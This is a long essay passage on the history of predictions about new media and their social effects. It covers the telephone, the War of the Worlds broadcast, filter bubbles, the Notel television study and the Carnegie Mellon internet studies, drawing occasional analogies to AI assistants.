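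Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, did much better than Negroponte when he predicted in 1994 that there would be 300 million users by the end of the decade. Book and Frontani note that predictors took a risk when they gave dates and numbers, and that most used phrases such as "in the years ahead" instead. Negroponte therefore looks worse than people whose predictions were too vague to be proved wrong.

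Some forecasts for media before the internet also gave dates that were too early. In a 1912 article in Elon University's collection of telephone predictions, S. C. Gilfillan expected moving pictures with sound in every home and wrote of "the home theatre of 1930". Television did not reach half of American households until about 1954.

### Hopes of peace and democracy

John J. Carty, chief engineer of AT&T, predicted that a world telephone system would make a common language necessary and join all peoples "into one brotherhood". He expected a great voice to proclaim peace on earth. People had similar hopes for the telegraph in the 1850s and later for the internet. Book and Frontani quote a writer in *Wired* who looked forward to "an 'Athens without slaves'", in which people could provide information as easily as they consumed it.

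In *When Old Technologies Were New* (1988), the historian Carolyn Marvin uses electrical trade journals and the popular press of the late nineteenth century to examine where hopes for new media came from. Electrical experts wrote confidently that better communication would end misunderstanding between nations. Marvin points out that they usually imagined foreigners becoming more like them, and rarely considered that foreigners might influence them or that contact might cause new quarrels. In the terms used for AI assistants, they predicted convergence and assumed that everyone else would adopt their opinions.

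Carty's prediction was wrong as he stated it, since the Second World War began twelve years after commercial telephone service opened between New York and London. A weaker version, that telephones made some conflicts less likely, might be true, but we can't settle the question from archives because nobody can observe the same century without telephones.

### Alarm about harm

Marvin also collected fears about the telephone. Families worried that it would let unsuitable men court their daughters unseen, and a Philadelphia editor reportedly warned readers in 1894 that they might catch a contagious disease by telephoning the sick. Marvin found many such stories in journals written by and for electrical experts, who enjoyed laughing at the public's ignorance, so the stories are better evidence of what experts thought of ordinary people than of what ordinary people believed.

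The most famous alarm about a medium's power over belief is about radio. On 30 October 1938 the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's version of *The War of the Worlds*, told partly as news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey. The next day's newspapers reported panic across the country.

The Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril investigated in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940). He estimated that about 6 million people heard the programme, that 28% of them took it for news, and that 70% of those were frightened or disturbed:

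6 million × 0.28 × 0.70 ≈ 1.2 million

Cantril's team also interviewed 135 people, most of them chosen because the broadcast had upset them. Cantril concluded that listeners differed in what he called critical ability. Some checked the story, by trying another station, for example, while others looked for confirmation and found it in whatever they saw, such as an empty street. For decades textbooks treated the episode as proof that radio could make people believe almost anything.

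Later historians have disputed much of this account, arguing that some listeners believed in the Martians but that there was no mass panic. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow, in *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* (2013), cite a ratings firm that telephoned about 5,000 households that night, of which only 2% said they were listening to the programme. Cantril's audience figure relied partly on a poll taken some six weeks later, when people who had only read about the broadcast could easily have falsely remembered hearing it. The poll's words for fear also covered everything from unease to flight. Newspapers had been losing advertising to radio and had reason to portray it as irresponsible. In *Broadcast Hysteria* (2015), A. Brad Schwartz examined nearly 2,000 letters that listeners sent to Welles and to the government. A minority of the writers had been terrified, but most had not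 been frightened at all.

The officials and editors alarmed in 1938 were mostly worried about what other people would believe. In 1983, the sociologist W. Phillips Davison used the term "third-person effect" for this tendency to think a message influences others more than oneself. In one of his examples, from the Pacific in the Second World War, Japanese planes dropped leaflets on a unit of Black American soldiers with white officers, urging the soldiers not to risk their lives in a white man's war. Davison knew of no evidence that the leaflets affected the soldiers, but the officers withdrew the unit the next day.

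Paul, Salwen and Dupagne combined 32 studies in 2000 and found a clear tendency for people to think media influence others more than themselves. The average person can't be less influenced than average, so people must be overestimating the effect on others, underestimating the effect on themselves, or both. If they mainly overestimate the effect on others, public alarm about AI assistants is probably exaggerated. If they mainly underestimate the effect on themselves, the alarm could be about right, except that the people raising it are wrong to think themselves immune. Most studies of this tendency can't distinguish these cases, because they collect opinions about influence instead of measuring it.

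The psychologist Amy Orben explains why alarms keep returning in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). She begins with a 1941 paper by the paediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied several hundred children and judged more than half of them severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Orben describes a cycle with four stages:

1. A new technology spreads, and the public grows worried about its effect on a vulnerable group, usually children.
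2. Politicians respond by asking scientists for answers.
3. Scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology.
4. Evidence accumulates too slowly to guide policy, a newer technology arrives, and attention moves to that.

Orben mainly argues that researchers have often failed to find out in time whether worries about new media were justified. She does not claim that the worries are always groundless. Preston's radio addicts grew up before anyone had settled how radio affected children, and by then people were asking about television.

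### The filter bubble

In *Being Digital*, Negroponte predicted that software would assemble a personal electronic newspaper for each reader, and he looked forward to it. By 2011, the activist Eli Pariser was warning about the same idea. He argued in *The Filter Bubble* that Google and Facebook were quietly choosing what each person saw based on past behavior, so people would meet fewer opposing views and no longer share a common picture of the world. When he asked two friends to search for "BP" during the company's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, one got news of the spill and the other got investment information. Pariser's forecast of fragmentation was specific enough for researchers to test.

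Evidence from search engines went mostly against the prediction that personalization would show people very different results. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannak et al., 2013) compared the Google results of 200 people who ran the same queries. On average, 11.7% of results differed because of personalization, and much of that was due to the user's location.

Studies of Facebook gave mixed results. In 2015, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who worked for the company, reported on 10 million American users who had stated their politics. The ranking software reduced the news people saw from the other side by 5% for conservatives and 8% for liberals. Users' own choices of what to click reduced it by a further 17% for conservatives and 6% for liberals. These reductions are measured against what users' friends had shared, and friends already tended to agree with each other. Later work with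 better access to Facebook's data found more separation. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) calculated that the median American user got about half of the content in their feed from like-minded sources and about 15% from sources on the other side.

Pariser was right that many people see mostly their own side on Facebook, but he overstated the role of software relative to people's friendships and clicks. He was largely wrong about search. The studies all measured exposure, so they don't show whether a one-sided feed changes what anyone believes.

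### What the archives leave out

People remember predictions that make a good story, even when the story is false. Many histories of the telephone say that a committee at the telegraph company Western Union turned down Bell's patents in 1876, in a report that called the plan to put telephones in every city "idiotic on the face of it". Wondermark's *True Stuff* traced the report and found no sign of it in newspapers from 1876 to 1900 or in any document up to 1950. Copies were circulating among Boston engineers by the late 1950s, and an engineering journal printed the text in 1968. Accounts often say the committee sent the report to the company's president, Chauncey Depew, but Depew was a railroad lawyer.

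Western Union probably refused to buy Bell's telephone patents, although the $100,000 price comes from what Bell's assistant Thomas Watson remembered nearly forty years later. But the company bought rival patents, hired Thomas Edison to improve on Bell's design, and was soon making its own telephones. The story is therefore poor evidence that established companies cannot see new technology coming.

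Genuine quotations also change as people repeat them. Caslon Analytics' *Digital Environment guide* gives a famous 1878 remark by William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, as "The Americans have need of the telephone, but we do not." In the longer version that Elon University reproduces, Preece said that Americans needed the telephone more because Britain had plenty of messengers and servants. This is the kind of market argument Pool thought forecasters needed. Preece also supported the telephone and demonstrated one to British scientists, according to Digital Trends' *Top 10 Bad Tech Predictions*. As late as 1972, only 42% of British households had a telephone, ten years after the American share had reached 80%. Cheap messengers can't explain the gap in 1972, but Preece had reason to expect slower adoption in Britain.

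Even an accurately quoted forecast can be too vague to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, discusses a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast came true early if wide access means thousands of people, but long after 1991 if it means billions. He adds that old forecasts rarely come with a stated confidence or a simple baseline method for comparison. Without that comparison, a high score may only mean that the predictions were easy.

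Forecasters often had little reason to be accurate. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* (2005) notes that people who predict the consequences of a technology often hope to profit from it. Someone raising money for an internet company in 1995 gained more from an exciting prediction than from a correct one, as AI companies do now.

A percentage of correct predictions also leaves out developments that nobody predicted, which Kott and Perconti call perhaps the most profound limitation of their study. A forecaster could be right about all ten items on a list and still miss the development that mattered most.

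Finally, a warning can lead people to prevent what it predicts. An 1889 editorial that Wondermark quotes as quaint called the telephone's network of wires "a perpetual menace to life and property". That October, a lineman named John Feeks was electrocuted in the overhead wires above a Manhattan street, in front of a large crowd. The city had dangerous lines cut down, and companies moved their wires underground. Someone who judged the editorial by the number of later deaths might call it a false alarm, although the danger was real and people had acted to reduce it.

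### Whether past false alarms are reassuring

People often answer worries about a new medium with a list of old ones. Plato's Socrates thought writing would weaken memory, critics of printing feared it would cause ignorance, and critics of the telephone expected it to ruin family life. The list shows that people raise an alarm about nearly every new medium, whether or not it turns out to be harmful, so an alarm is weak evidence of harm and no evidence of safety.

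Suppose one new medium in five does serious harm, and that critics raise an alarm about 95% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones. Once critics have raised an alarm, the chance that the medium is harmful is:

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90) ≈ 0.21

The probability of harm in this example was 20% before the alarm. Four out of five alarms are false, but an alarm still isn't evidence against harm. It would be only if critics complained less about harmful media than about harmless ones, which seems unlikely.

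The one-in-five figure is invented, and lists of old panics are a poor source for the real one because they leave out the alarms that came true, which are less amusing to readers. Early critics said that the telephone would help criminals and let strangers intrude on the home, and phone scams have proved them partly right. Comparisons between districts have shown that radio shifted votes in Germany in the early 1930s. AI assistants also differ from earlier media in ways that could matter. For example, they can answer a user's objections, which a radio programme could not do.

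Even the Martian scare ended differently in Ecuador. In February 1949, a radio station in Quito broadcast its own version of *The War of the Worlds*, and many listeners ran into the streets. When they learned it was fiction, a crowd set fire to the building that housed the station, and several people died.

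## Company records and users' accounts: uses the makers did not plan

Many of the failed predictions about the telephone assumed that people would use it as its sellers intended. Old sales manuals, company speeches and customers' complaints show how differently people could use it. They are poor evidence of how common an unplanned use was, because companies kept what mattered to their business and people wrote down what amused or annoyed them.

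The best-studied case comes from the sociologist Claude Fischer, whose article "Touch Someone" (1988) traces when the industry began selling telephones as a way to keep up with friends and family. Fischer read advertisements from before the Second World War, along with sales manuals, trade journals and internal papers from AT&T, its regional companies (together called the Bell System) and some of their independent rivals.

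### How the industry sold the telephone

The first promoters thought of the telephone as a kind of telegraph. *Early Telephone Etiquette* reproduces an exchange in which someone asks whether the receiving operators will have to learn shorthand. One promoter supposes they will, and explains that in trials the speaker usually paused after each sentence so the listener could write it down.

Companies sold telephones mainly to businesses. Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn't the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* (2016) describes early advertisements that promised business owners a "sixth sense" of what was happening at their distant operations. Advertisers suggested that other customers use the telephone to order groceries and send urgent messages, according to the radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity. The company magazine *Bell Telephone News* praised the telephone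 for matching harvest workers with Kansas farms that needed them.

Telephone companies considered chatting a misuse of the telephone. Fischer says in WNYC Studios' *Smooth Operator* that for about half a century telephone directories carried notices telling people to be quick and then get off the line. In 1909 a telephone manager who wanted less "idle gossip" surveyed local calls and classed 30% of them as such, with an average length of seven and a half minutes.

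Women did much of the chatting. The abstract of Fischer's *Gender and the Residential Telephone*, copied on the blog moazedi (2020), argues that women "appropriated" for social ends a device that companies had marketed first for business and then for housework. In *The Call of the Telephone*, an old item in a Utah newspaper, a husband kept home for a week by influenza estimated that the telephone rang three times an hour from nine in the morning until ten at night. At five minutes a call, that came to over three hours a day, much of it social visiting. His wife sometimes begged him to answer for her, though she sounded lively once she was talking. He was ill and bored, so his estimate is not reliable, and his household was probably busier than most.

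### When the sales message changed

Fischer dates the change to the 1920s, although there were earlier signs. In 1911, a Californian company advertised its service as a cure for the loneliness of farmers' wives. A 1921 Bell advertisement described a family catching up on gossip by long-distance call every Thursday night. Later in the decade, Bell told long-distance customers, "Your voice is you!"

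Arthur Page, a former magazine editor who ran AT&T's public relations, made the clearest statement from inside the company in June 1928. In *Public Relations and Sales*, a speech to the Bell System's commercial managers, Page (1928) said that discouraging frivolous conversation made no more commercial sense than car makers asking people to drive only on "a serious errand". He had cars in mind throughout the speech. More Americans owned cars than telephones, and the car industry had spent about $120 million on advertising in 1927, compared with $3.5 million for telephones.

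Most of what Page proposed, though, was about comfort. He wanted people to have a telephone beside their armchair so they wouldn't have to run to the coat closet, and he had spent $96,000 that year advertising "comfort and convenience" in women's magazines, including coloured handsets and systems with several telephones. Page was abandoning the rule against chatting, but his speech is not evidence that the company had reorganized itself around friendship. By 1931 a Bell sales manual was more direct, recommending regular calls because friendships did not last long on letters alone.

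One possible reason telephone companies took so long to promote sociable local calls is that many customers paid a flat monthly rate for them, so extra conversation brought in no money and kept operators and shared lines busy. Suppose a family pays $2 a month and each call costs the company half a cent in operators' time. Sixty calls a month would cost the company 30 cents, but 600 would cost it $3, more than the family pays. Customers paid for each long-distance call, which may be why companies promoted sociable long-distance calls early. Fischer also found that E. J. Hall, an AT&T executive who had introduced charges based on use in Buffalo in 1880, defended trivial calls long before his colleagues did.

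Fischer puts more weight on culture. The industry's first leaders had come from the telegraph business, where customers paid by the word and brevity was a virtue. Their successors came from marketing and journalism. Both explanations fit the timing, and one country's history isn't enough to distinguish between them. Europe offers a rough comparison, because governments there took over the telephone companies and put them under their telegraph services. The Engines of Our Ingenuity reports that the telephone in Europe remained a tool for business and news. That favours the cultural explanation a little, although European telephones were also scarcer, which would have discouraged chatting under any management.

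### How far the companies shaped their users

Fischer concludes, in the English abstract of *Gardez le contact!* (1990), the French version of the article, that "the consumers alone" turned the telephone into a way to socialize. *Disciplining Telephone Users*, a conference paper in business history, argues that such accounts give users too much credit. Many people ignored the companies' rules, but the paper holds that advertising, printed instructions and correction by operators "largely succeeded" over time. By the 1920s Americans answered promptly, followed the expected scripts and talked with predictable efficiency.

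People did need to be taught how to use the telephone. One Californian instruction was for men to keep their moustaches out of the mouthpiece, according to Futility Closet's *Brave New World* (2023). Some early customers gave up, including a subscriber in Leeds who complained in an 1881 letter to a newspaper, quoted in *Troublesome telephony*, that he could visit most people faster than he could telephone them. Companies were well placed to teach callers, because an operator connected every call and could correct mistakes on the spot.

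Telephone companies did not get their way on everything, even manners. The winner of a Bell essay contest in 1910 condemned callers who blurted out "Hello!" and wanted them to start by saying who was calling and for whom. By the 1920s the etiquette writer Emily Post had accepted "Hello".

The business history mostly covers how people handled a call, where customers and companies wanted the same result, since a call fails if nobody answers. Fischer's account mostly covers what people called about, where the interests of customers and companies conflicted. The 1909 survey is good evidence that thirty years of instruction had not stopped customers from chatting.

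But Page's speech also counts against Fischer's stronger claim. Page complained that the public had come to regard the telephone as a necessity "not to be trifled with", and that such an idea takes as long to remove as to plant. If he was right, the companies' message had worked well enough to hold back the use they now wanted. He had a reason to say so, though, because he was asking for a campaign to reverse that idea. In *Address*, Page (1930) later described a survey of 2,500 people in Pittsburgh, in which 17% could name something specific from an AT&T advertisement, when advertising people had guessed 5% to 8%. This doesn't show that people did what the advertisements asked.

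Most likely, users started making sociable telephone calls, and the companies first slowed the spread of the practice and then encouraged it. Nobody recorded the purpose of calls regularly enough to show how much difference the companies made.

### Four other media

The telephone is the usual example of a technology that people used in ways its makers did not plan, but the same happened with the phonograph, radio, Minitel (a French network of small terminals connected to telephone lines) and text messaging. The table below gives the time from each technology's first public version to when businesses were selling the unplanned use.

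| Medium | Planned use | Use that grew | Time taken | What drove the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Business and errands | Conversation | About 45 years | Users' habits, then new managers |
| Phonograph | Office dictation | Recorded music | About 12 years | Coin-operated machines |
| Radio | Messages between two stations | Broadcasting | About 23 years | Amateur listeners and sales of sets |
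| Minitel | Telephone directory | Chat with strangers | 2 or 3 years | Anonymity and billing by the minute |
| Text messaging | Notices and short work messages | Conversation among friends | About 7 years | Low prices and young users |

Thomas Edison was inspired to invent the phonograph partly by a wish to record business telephone calls, according to Recording History's *Early Telephone Surveillance Recording*. In an 1878 article he listed ten uses for it, with dictation first and music fourth. About ten years later a company leased improved machines to offices, where they often broke down and stenographers disliked them. In November 1889 Louis Glass, who managed one of the regional phonograph companies, put a coin-operated phonograph in a San Francisco saloon. It took in about $1,000 within six months. Edison worried that such machines would make the phonograph look like a toy, but by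 1896 he was selling models for home entertainment. Dictation machines remained a smaller business for most of the next century.

Guglielmo Marconi's company sold radio to ships and navies as a telegraph without wires. Anyone with a receiver could listen in, which was a serious defect in a private message service. But amateurs enjoyed listening, and in 1920 a Westinghouse engineer named Frank Conrad was playing records for them from his garage near Pittsburgh. When a local department store advertised receivers for hearing Conrad's concerts, a Westinghouse executive realized the company could sell sets to the public by giving people something to hear. The company's station, KDKA, opened within weeks. This change mattered more for public belief than any other in the table, because broadcasting made radio an intermediary between the public and distant events. A forecaster in 1910 who assumed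 radio would keep carrying messages between ships would have expected it to have almost no effect on public opinion.

The French telephone authority gave away Minitel terminals from the early 1980s, partly to replace printed directories. On a trial service in Strasbourg, users began writing to each other through a function meant to let staff help people in difficulty. From 1984 the authority charged for many services by the minute on the ordinary telephone bill, which did not name them, and shared the money with the companies that ran them. Chat services, many of them erotic, multiplied. The directory remained the service people called most often, so chat added to the planned use without replacing it.

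Text messaging is the weakest example of an unplanned use, because the European engineers who designed it in the mid-1980s allowed for messages between individuals. Network operators, however, expected it to be useful mainly for voicemail alerts and brief messages to people at work. The first text was sent in December 1992. In 1995 the average customer on networks using the European standard sent fewer than one text a month, but by the end of 2000 the average was about 35. By then, prepaid phones had given teenagers access to the service, and they could text silently in class for less than the cost of a call.

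The times in the table, like adoption speeds, depend heavily on the starting dates. Edison's first phonograph used tinfoil that wore out after a few plays, so nobody could have built a music business on it in 1878. The change took a year or two if counted from the improved machines of the late 1880s. Some of radio's 23 years were likewise spent developing equipment that could carry a voice. The long delays were therefore not all caused by makers misunderstanding their customers.

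### How an unplanned use grows

These cases suggest a cycle that begins with makers copying the nearest older technology. The makers often come from that older business and keep its prices and its idea of a proper customer. Telegraph men ran the telephone companies, and when AT&T opened a radio station in 1922, it rented out airtime much as it charged for telephone calls.

Some users then find that the new device meets an existing social need with less money or effort than what they had before. A farmer's wife who would have needed an afternoon to visit a neighbour could talk to her by telephone in ten minutes, at no extra charge on a flat rate. Users often noticed such savings before the makers did because they were the ones spending the money or effort.

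Makers may resist a new use, especially if it costs them money or embarrasses them. To control it they have to measure it, as the manager did in 1909, and a later manager can use the same figures to estimate how large the market could be. The company begins to promote the use when it finds a way to earn from it or when people with other assumptions take charge.

Companies vary most in how much they resist uses they did not plan. The telephone industry earned little from local chat and resisted it for decades, while the French authority took a share of every minute and had little reason to object. A forecaster can therefore learn something about timing from how a company charges. A company that sells an AI assistant for a flat monthly fee is in roughly the position of a telephone company in 1909, unless advertising or a higher price makes long conversations profitable.

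All five cases are in the table because the use changed, so they can't show how often this happens. Television is a counterexample, since American broadcasters sold it after 1945 as home entertainment and families used it for that. Its makers had also copied the nearest older medium, in this case radio broadcasting, and they correctly predicted how people would use it.

### Two theories of how users shape technology

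Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out the theory of the social construction of technology in a 1984 article, with the bicycle as their main example. Young men in the 1870s valued the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and dangerous, while many women and older people saw the danger as a reason to stay off it. People who share a view of a device form what Pinch and Bijker call a relevant social group, and they call the disagreement between groups interpretative flexibility. The disagreement ends in closure, when most people settle on one understanding of what the device is for. Air-filled tyres, for example, began as a way to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists laughed at them until riders who used them started winning, and then everyone could agree that the tyres were for speed.

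On this theory, a forecaster should list the groups using a new medium and find out what problem each thinks it solves. As long as the answers differ widely, it is too early to project one group's use onto the whole population. Telephone managers and their female customers disagreed in this way for about forty years. Closure, the point at which the groups settle on a shared view of the technology, is hard to recognize until after it has happened. The political theorist Langdon Winner raised a larger objection in 1993, and a serious one for anyone forecasting beliefs: the approach explains how a technology came to be but explains little about how it then affects people's lives.

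Roger Silverstone and colleagues developed a different theory, domestication, in Britain around 1990 by studying how families live with their televisions, telephones and computers. They described four processes. A household acquires the device (appropriation), gives it a place in the home (objectification), fits it into daily routines (incorporation) and uses it to show or tell outsiders something about itself (conversion). Page was describing objectification when he complained about telephones in coat closets, where people will order coal but are less likely to talk for half an hour.

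A forecaster using the domestication approach looks for small facts that adoption surveys omit, such as which room a device is in, when people turn to it and who in the family objects. The husband with influenza mentioned several of these in a few lines. Researchers usually collect this evidence through long interviews with a few households, so it can suggest that a routine is forming but can't show what share of the population has it.

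### Whether anyone could have foreseen these uses

Somebody had usually thought of the new use beforehand. Alexander Graham Bell expected people to use his telephone socially, Edison included music in his list of uses for the phonograph, and David Sarnoff of the American Marconi company proposed a "Radio Music Box" for the home in about 1916. Hungary's telephone newspaper had shown even earlier that there was demand for broadcasting. A 1902 novel by Theodor Herzl describes a similar service, much like commercial radio but carried by wire. According to United States Early Radio History, the service's advertisements are so funny that listeners often don't notice what they are until the end.

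These people lacked a way to tell which of several plausible uses would become the main one. Three signs might have helped. The most useful was probably a company rule against a particular use, since companies rarely forbid what nobody does. Another was a change in who could reach whom. The engineer Colin Cherry argued in a 1976 essay, quoted in American Heritage, that the telephone exchange deserved more celebration than the telephone, because the exchange opened up the new uses. Once any two subscribers could talk, a forecaster had good reason to expect ordinary conversation. The last sign was price, particularly where an extra minute or message cost the user nothing.

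All three signs would also have pointed to uses that never became common. Churches experimented with the telephone too, for example, and hardly anyone now hears a sermon that way. A fair test would list every minor use that people reported in, say, 1890, note which of them showed these signs, and count how many of those had become major uses by 1930. Histories like Fischer's start with the use that became dominant, so we can't calculate the signs' success rate from them. The test is easier to set up in advance for AI assistants, because usage logs record minor uses, such as asking for company or comfort, while they are still minor.

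## Community studies and household surveys: how daily and social life changed

Fischer could show from company records that people chatted on the telephone, but not whether they then saw less of their neighbours. To find that out, researchers have to follow towns or families for years while a new medium arrives. Changes in social life matter for forecasts of belief because friends and neighbours are intermediaries too. The woman with the flat may hear about the property tax from her sister. If an AI assistant takes up time she used to spend with her sister, what she believes about the city could change even if she never asks the assistant about rents.

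### The telephone in three Californian towns

Early commentators disagreed about how the telephone would affect local life. The journalist Rayman reports that some feared it would stop people visiting their friends. The sociologist Charles Horton Cooley thought it would weaken local ties in favour of national ones. In a 1933 report for President Hoover, Malcolm Willey and Stuart Rice argued that it simply replaced talk over the back fence.

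Fischer tested these ideas in *America Calling* (1992), which covers the years to 1940. His team studied Antioch, Palo Alto and San Rafael, three towns near San Francisco. They worked out which homes had a telephone, and who lived there, from directories and household records. They used newspapers and voting records to see whether residents' interests were shifting beyond their town, and they recorded the memories of 35 elderly residents.

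The telephone seems to have made people more sociable. According to a blog summary, *Claude Fischer's America Calling* (2013), telephones made gatherings easier to arrange, so people met in person more often. Women did much of the arranging, and homes with more adult women were more likely to have a telephone. People mostly called those they already knew, which strengthened local ties. Contacts outside town also grew, but Fischer saw no general decline in local life.

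The telephone also became ordinary within a generation or two. By the 1920s middle-class residents took it for granted, and Fischer's interviewees remembered their families' first cars more vividly than their first telephones. He concluded that Americans used the telephone to do more of what they already did, and that it did not change their way of life much.

The evidence is thinnest on loneliness. Psychologists had no standard loneliness questionnaire until the 1970s, so Fischer had to rely on memories and on what people wrote at the time, especially about farm wives. These sources suggest that the telephone relieved more loneliness than it caused. But all 35 interviewees lived in the three towns, so the sample excluded anyone whose ties had loosened enough for them to move away. Reed (2000), in *Book Review*, also calls Fischer's selective use of some documents questionable. Cars reached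 the same towns in the same decades, so it is hard to tell whether cars or telephones kept friends in touch.

### A town that got television late

The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams had better comparisons. In 1973 her team learned that a Canadian town of about 700 people was soon to get television for the first time. The town lay in a valley that the signal did not reach, though it was not especially remote. The researchers called it Notel and compared it with two similar towns that they called Unitel, which had one channel, and Multitel, which had several. They tested people in all three just before Notel's television service began and again two years later. *The Town Without Television*, McMillen's comic about the study, calls it an unrepeatable natural experiment.

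The comparison towns allow a simple calculation:

effect of television ≈ change in Notel − change in the other towns

Observers watched 45 young children at play and counted hits, shoves and bites. In Notel the rate rose 160%, from 0.43 to 1.12 acts a minute, while the other towns showed no significant change. Without the other towns, Williams's team could not have ruled out that children everywhere were becoming rougher, or that these children were just getting older.

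*The Impact of Television* (1986) reported that before television came, people in Notel went to a wider variety of club meetings and other events than people in the other towns. Two years later, attendance had dropped in Notel but not in the other towns. Participation in sport also fell, most clearly among young people.

Children's skills also changed. In tests before television arrived, Notel's children thought of more uses for everyday objects than other children did. Two years later they had lost this lead. Young children learning to read after television arrived were less fluent than those who had learned before it, though children who could already read well kept the skill. Vocabulary did not clearly change.

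The study's main weakness is that only one town got television. If Notel's most energetic club organizer had moved away in 1974, the figures might have looked much the same even without television. The 45 children are also not independent pieces of evidence, because they share a few playgrounds and one child who hits can lead several others to hit.

A much larger comparison casts doubt on the findings about skills. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Does Television Rot Your Brain?*, used the different dates at which television reached American cities to estimate that each extra year of television before school raised later test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores in a group). They could rule out a reduction of more than about 0.03 standard deviations. The two studies tested different ages and skills, so both could be right, but a forecaster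 should not assume from Notel that television made children worse at school.

### What television displaced

In a time diary, people write down everything they did in a day and when they did it. The entries have to add up to 24 hours, so if someone watches television for two hours, the researcher can see what those hours replaced. Ordinary surveys lack this check, and people who estimate the hours for each activity separately can easily report more than the 168 hours in a week.

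In 1965 and 1966 researchers in twelve countries collected time-use diaries using a common method. The sociologist John Robinson compared people who had a television with people in the same places who did not. Television owners spent less time on radio, the cinema, reading and visiting friends, and they slept a little less. By contrast, people with cars spent hardly more time travelling than people without them, apparently because they used the extra speed to go further. Robinson concluded that television had changed how people spent their days more than any other invention of the century.

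Television generally took the most time from activities that met the same need. Hilde Himmelweit and colleagues found that British children in the 1950s gave up radio, comics and the cinema when they became viewers. Book reading also dropped at first but later recovered. The internet in turn took time from television. A study of Pittsburgh households in 1998 and 1999 found that as people got online, television was the only home activity that declined overall.

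A new medium can also fill time that people have recently gained. In *Time for Life* (1997), Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey used diaries to estimate that Americans' free time grew from about 35 hours a week in 1965 to about 40 in 1985, while television viewing grew from about 10 hours to about 15. Nearly the whole gain went to television, but we can't tell from this how much of that time people would otherwise have spent with friends.

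In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam documented a decline in American civic life from roughly the late 1960s. The average American went to about twelve club meetings a year in the mid-1970s and about five by 1999. Putnam suggested that television and other electronic entertainment might account for up to a quarter of the decline in civic life. If that share applied to club meetings, electronic entertainment would explain at most just under two of the seven meetings lost.

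The main objection is that Putnam relied on a correlation. People who watched more television took part less in community life, but some may have stayed at home because they were ill, tired or shy, and watched more television as a result. Putnam had little evidence of cause besides the Notel study. The timing is also a problem, because most households had a television by 1955, well before the decline began. He answered that the damage showed only as a generation raised on television replaced its parents, but that generation differed from its parents in many other ways.

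Later evidence is mixed. In Indonesian villages, where the terrain affected how many channels people could receive, each extra channel was associated with about 7% fewer social groups. This supports Putnam's view of television, because the terrain does not depend on how much people like to stay at home. In 2009, Pew Research Center found little sign that newer communication technology was keeping Americans away from local social life. The sociologist Lane Kenworthy points out in *Social connections* that people have worried about declining social ties for at least 150 years.

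### The internet paradox

In 1995 and 1996 a team at Carnegie Mellon University gave Pittsburgh families a computer and internet access. Software recorded their time online, and surveys asked about their friends, family life and mood before they started and again one to two years later. Robert Kraut and colleagues published the results for 169 people in 73 households as *Internet paradox* (1998). Although people used the internet mostly to communicate, those who used it more talked less with their families, reported smaller social circles, and became lonelier and more depressed.

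The *New York Times* reported the study on its front page under the headline *Researchers Find Sad, Lonely World in Cyberspace* (1998). The effects were smaller than the headline suggests. Each extra hour online per week was associated with a rise of 0.03 points on a depression scale from 0 to 3 and 0.02 points on a loneliness scale from 1 to 5, or 0.15 and 0.1 points for someone online five hours a week. According to a reference work from ABC-CLIO, the average person's local circle shrank from 24 people to 23.

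The reporter also asked some participants whether they recognized themselves in the findings. Rabbi Alvin Berkun, who read the *Jerusalem Post* online and wrote to other rabbis, called the internet "a way of being connected", though he said his wife sometimes resented it. Their 17-year-old daughter, Rebecca, at first spent an hour or more a day in chat rooms, but then grew bored with them.

Kraut's team went back to the families in 1998 and also followed more than 400 people in households that had recently bought a computer or a television. *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) reports both results. An earlier version, by Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, gives the details. The table shows how people who used the internet more fared compared with those who used it less.

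| Outcome | Original families, first 12–18 months | Original families, after 2–3 years | Second sample, 1998–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local social circle | Shrank | No overall effect | Grew |
| Distant social circle | Shrank | No overall effect | Grew |
| Loneliness | Rose | Rose at first, then no effect | Fell for extraverts, rose for introverts |
| Mood | More depressive symptoms | More at first, then fewer | More positive feelings |
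| Stress | Rose | Rose | Rose |

The users may have changed. After three years the families were no longer beginners, and others may have tired of chat rooms, as Rebecca Berkun did. The internet had also changed. In 1995 few of the families' friends and relatives were online, so spending an evening on the internet usually took people away from them. By 1998 home access in the United States had more than quadrupled, and instant messaging had arrived. Kraut told Carnegie Mellon News, in *New Study Finds Internet Use To Be Less Depressing, But Stressful* (2001), that the internet was "a better place to be and live than it was in 1995".

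The other possible explanation is the sample. Researchers recruited the original families through high school journalism programmes and community organizations, and these families started with unusually strong social ties, which had more room to weaken. Teenagers who are about to leave school may also see their circle shrink whatever they do online. That could explain a general decline, but it does not easily explain why the decline was larger among heavier users.

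Kiesler and colleagues lean towards the explanation that the internet had changed, because two quite different samples gave similar results in the same years. But the second sample also had fewer computer novices, so experience could explain why both groups did better than the beginners of 1995.

Kraut's later review, *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being*, reports that heavier internet use again went with rising depression over a year in a national survey of 922 people that began in late 2000. But depression fell among those who communicated more with friends and family, and rose among those who spent more time meeting strangers. LIRNEasia's *ICTs and loneliness* (2012) reports that Fischer, after reviewing a range of research, thought most studies showed that internet users had more meaningful contact with others.

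Kraut's second sample also took a quiz on current events. Studies of social life rarely measure what people know about the world. Participants who used the internet more learned about as much national news as the others, but their knowledge of Pittsburgh declined. We would expect this if they had replaced local news or gossip with something less local, but the decline was tiny and the researchers tested many outcomes.

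### Chatbots and loneliness

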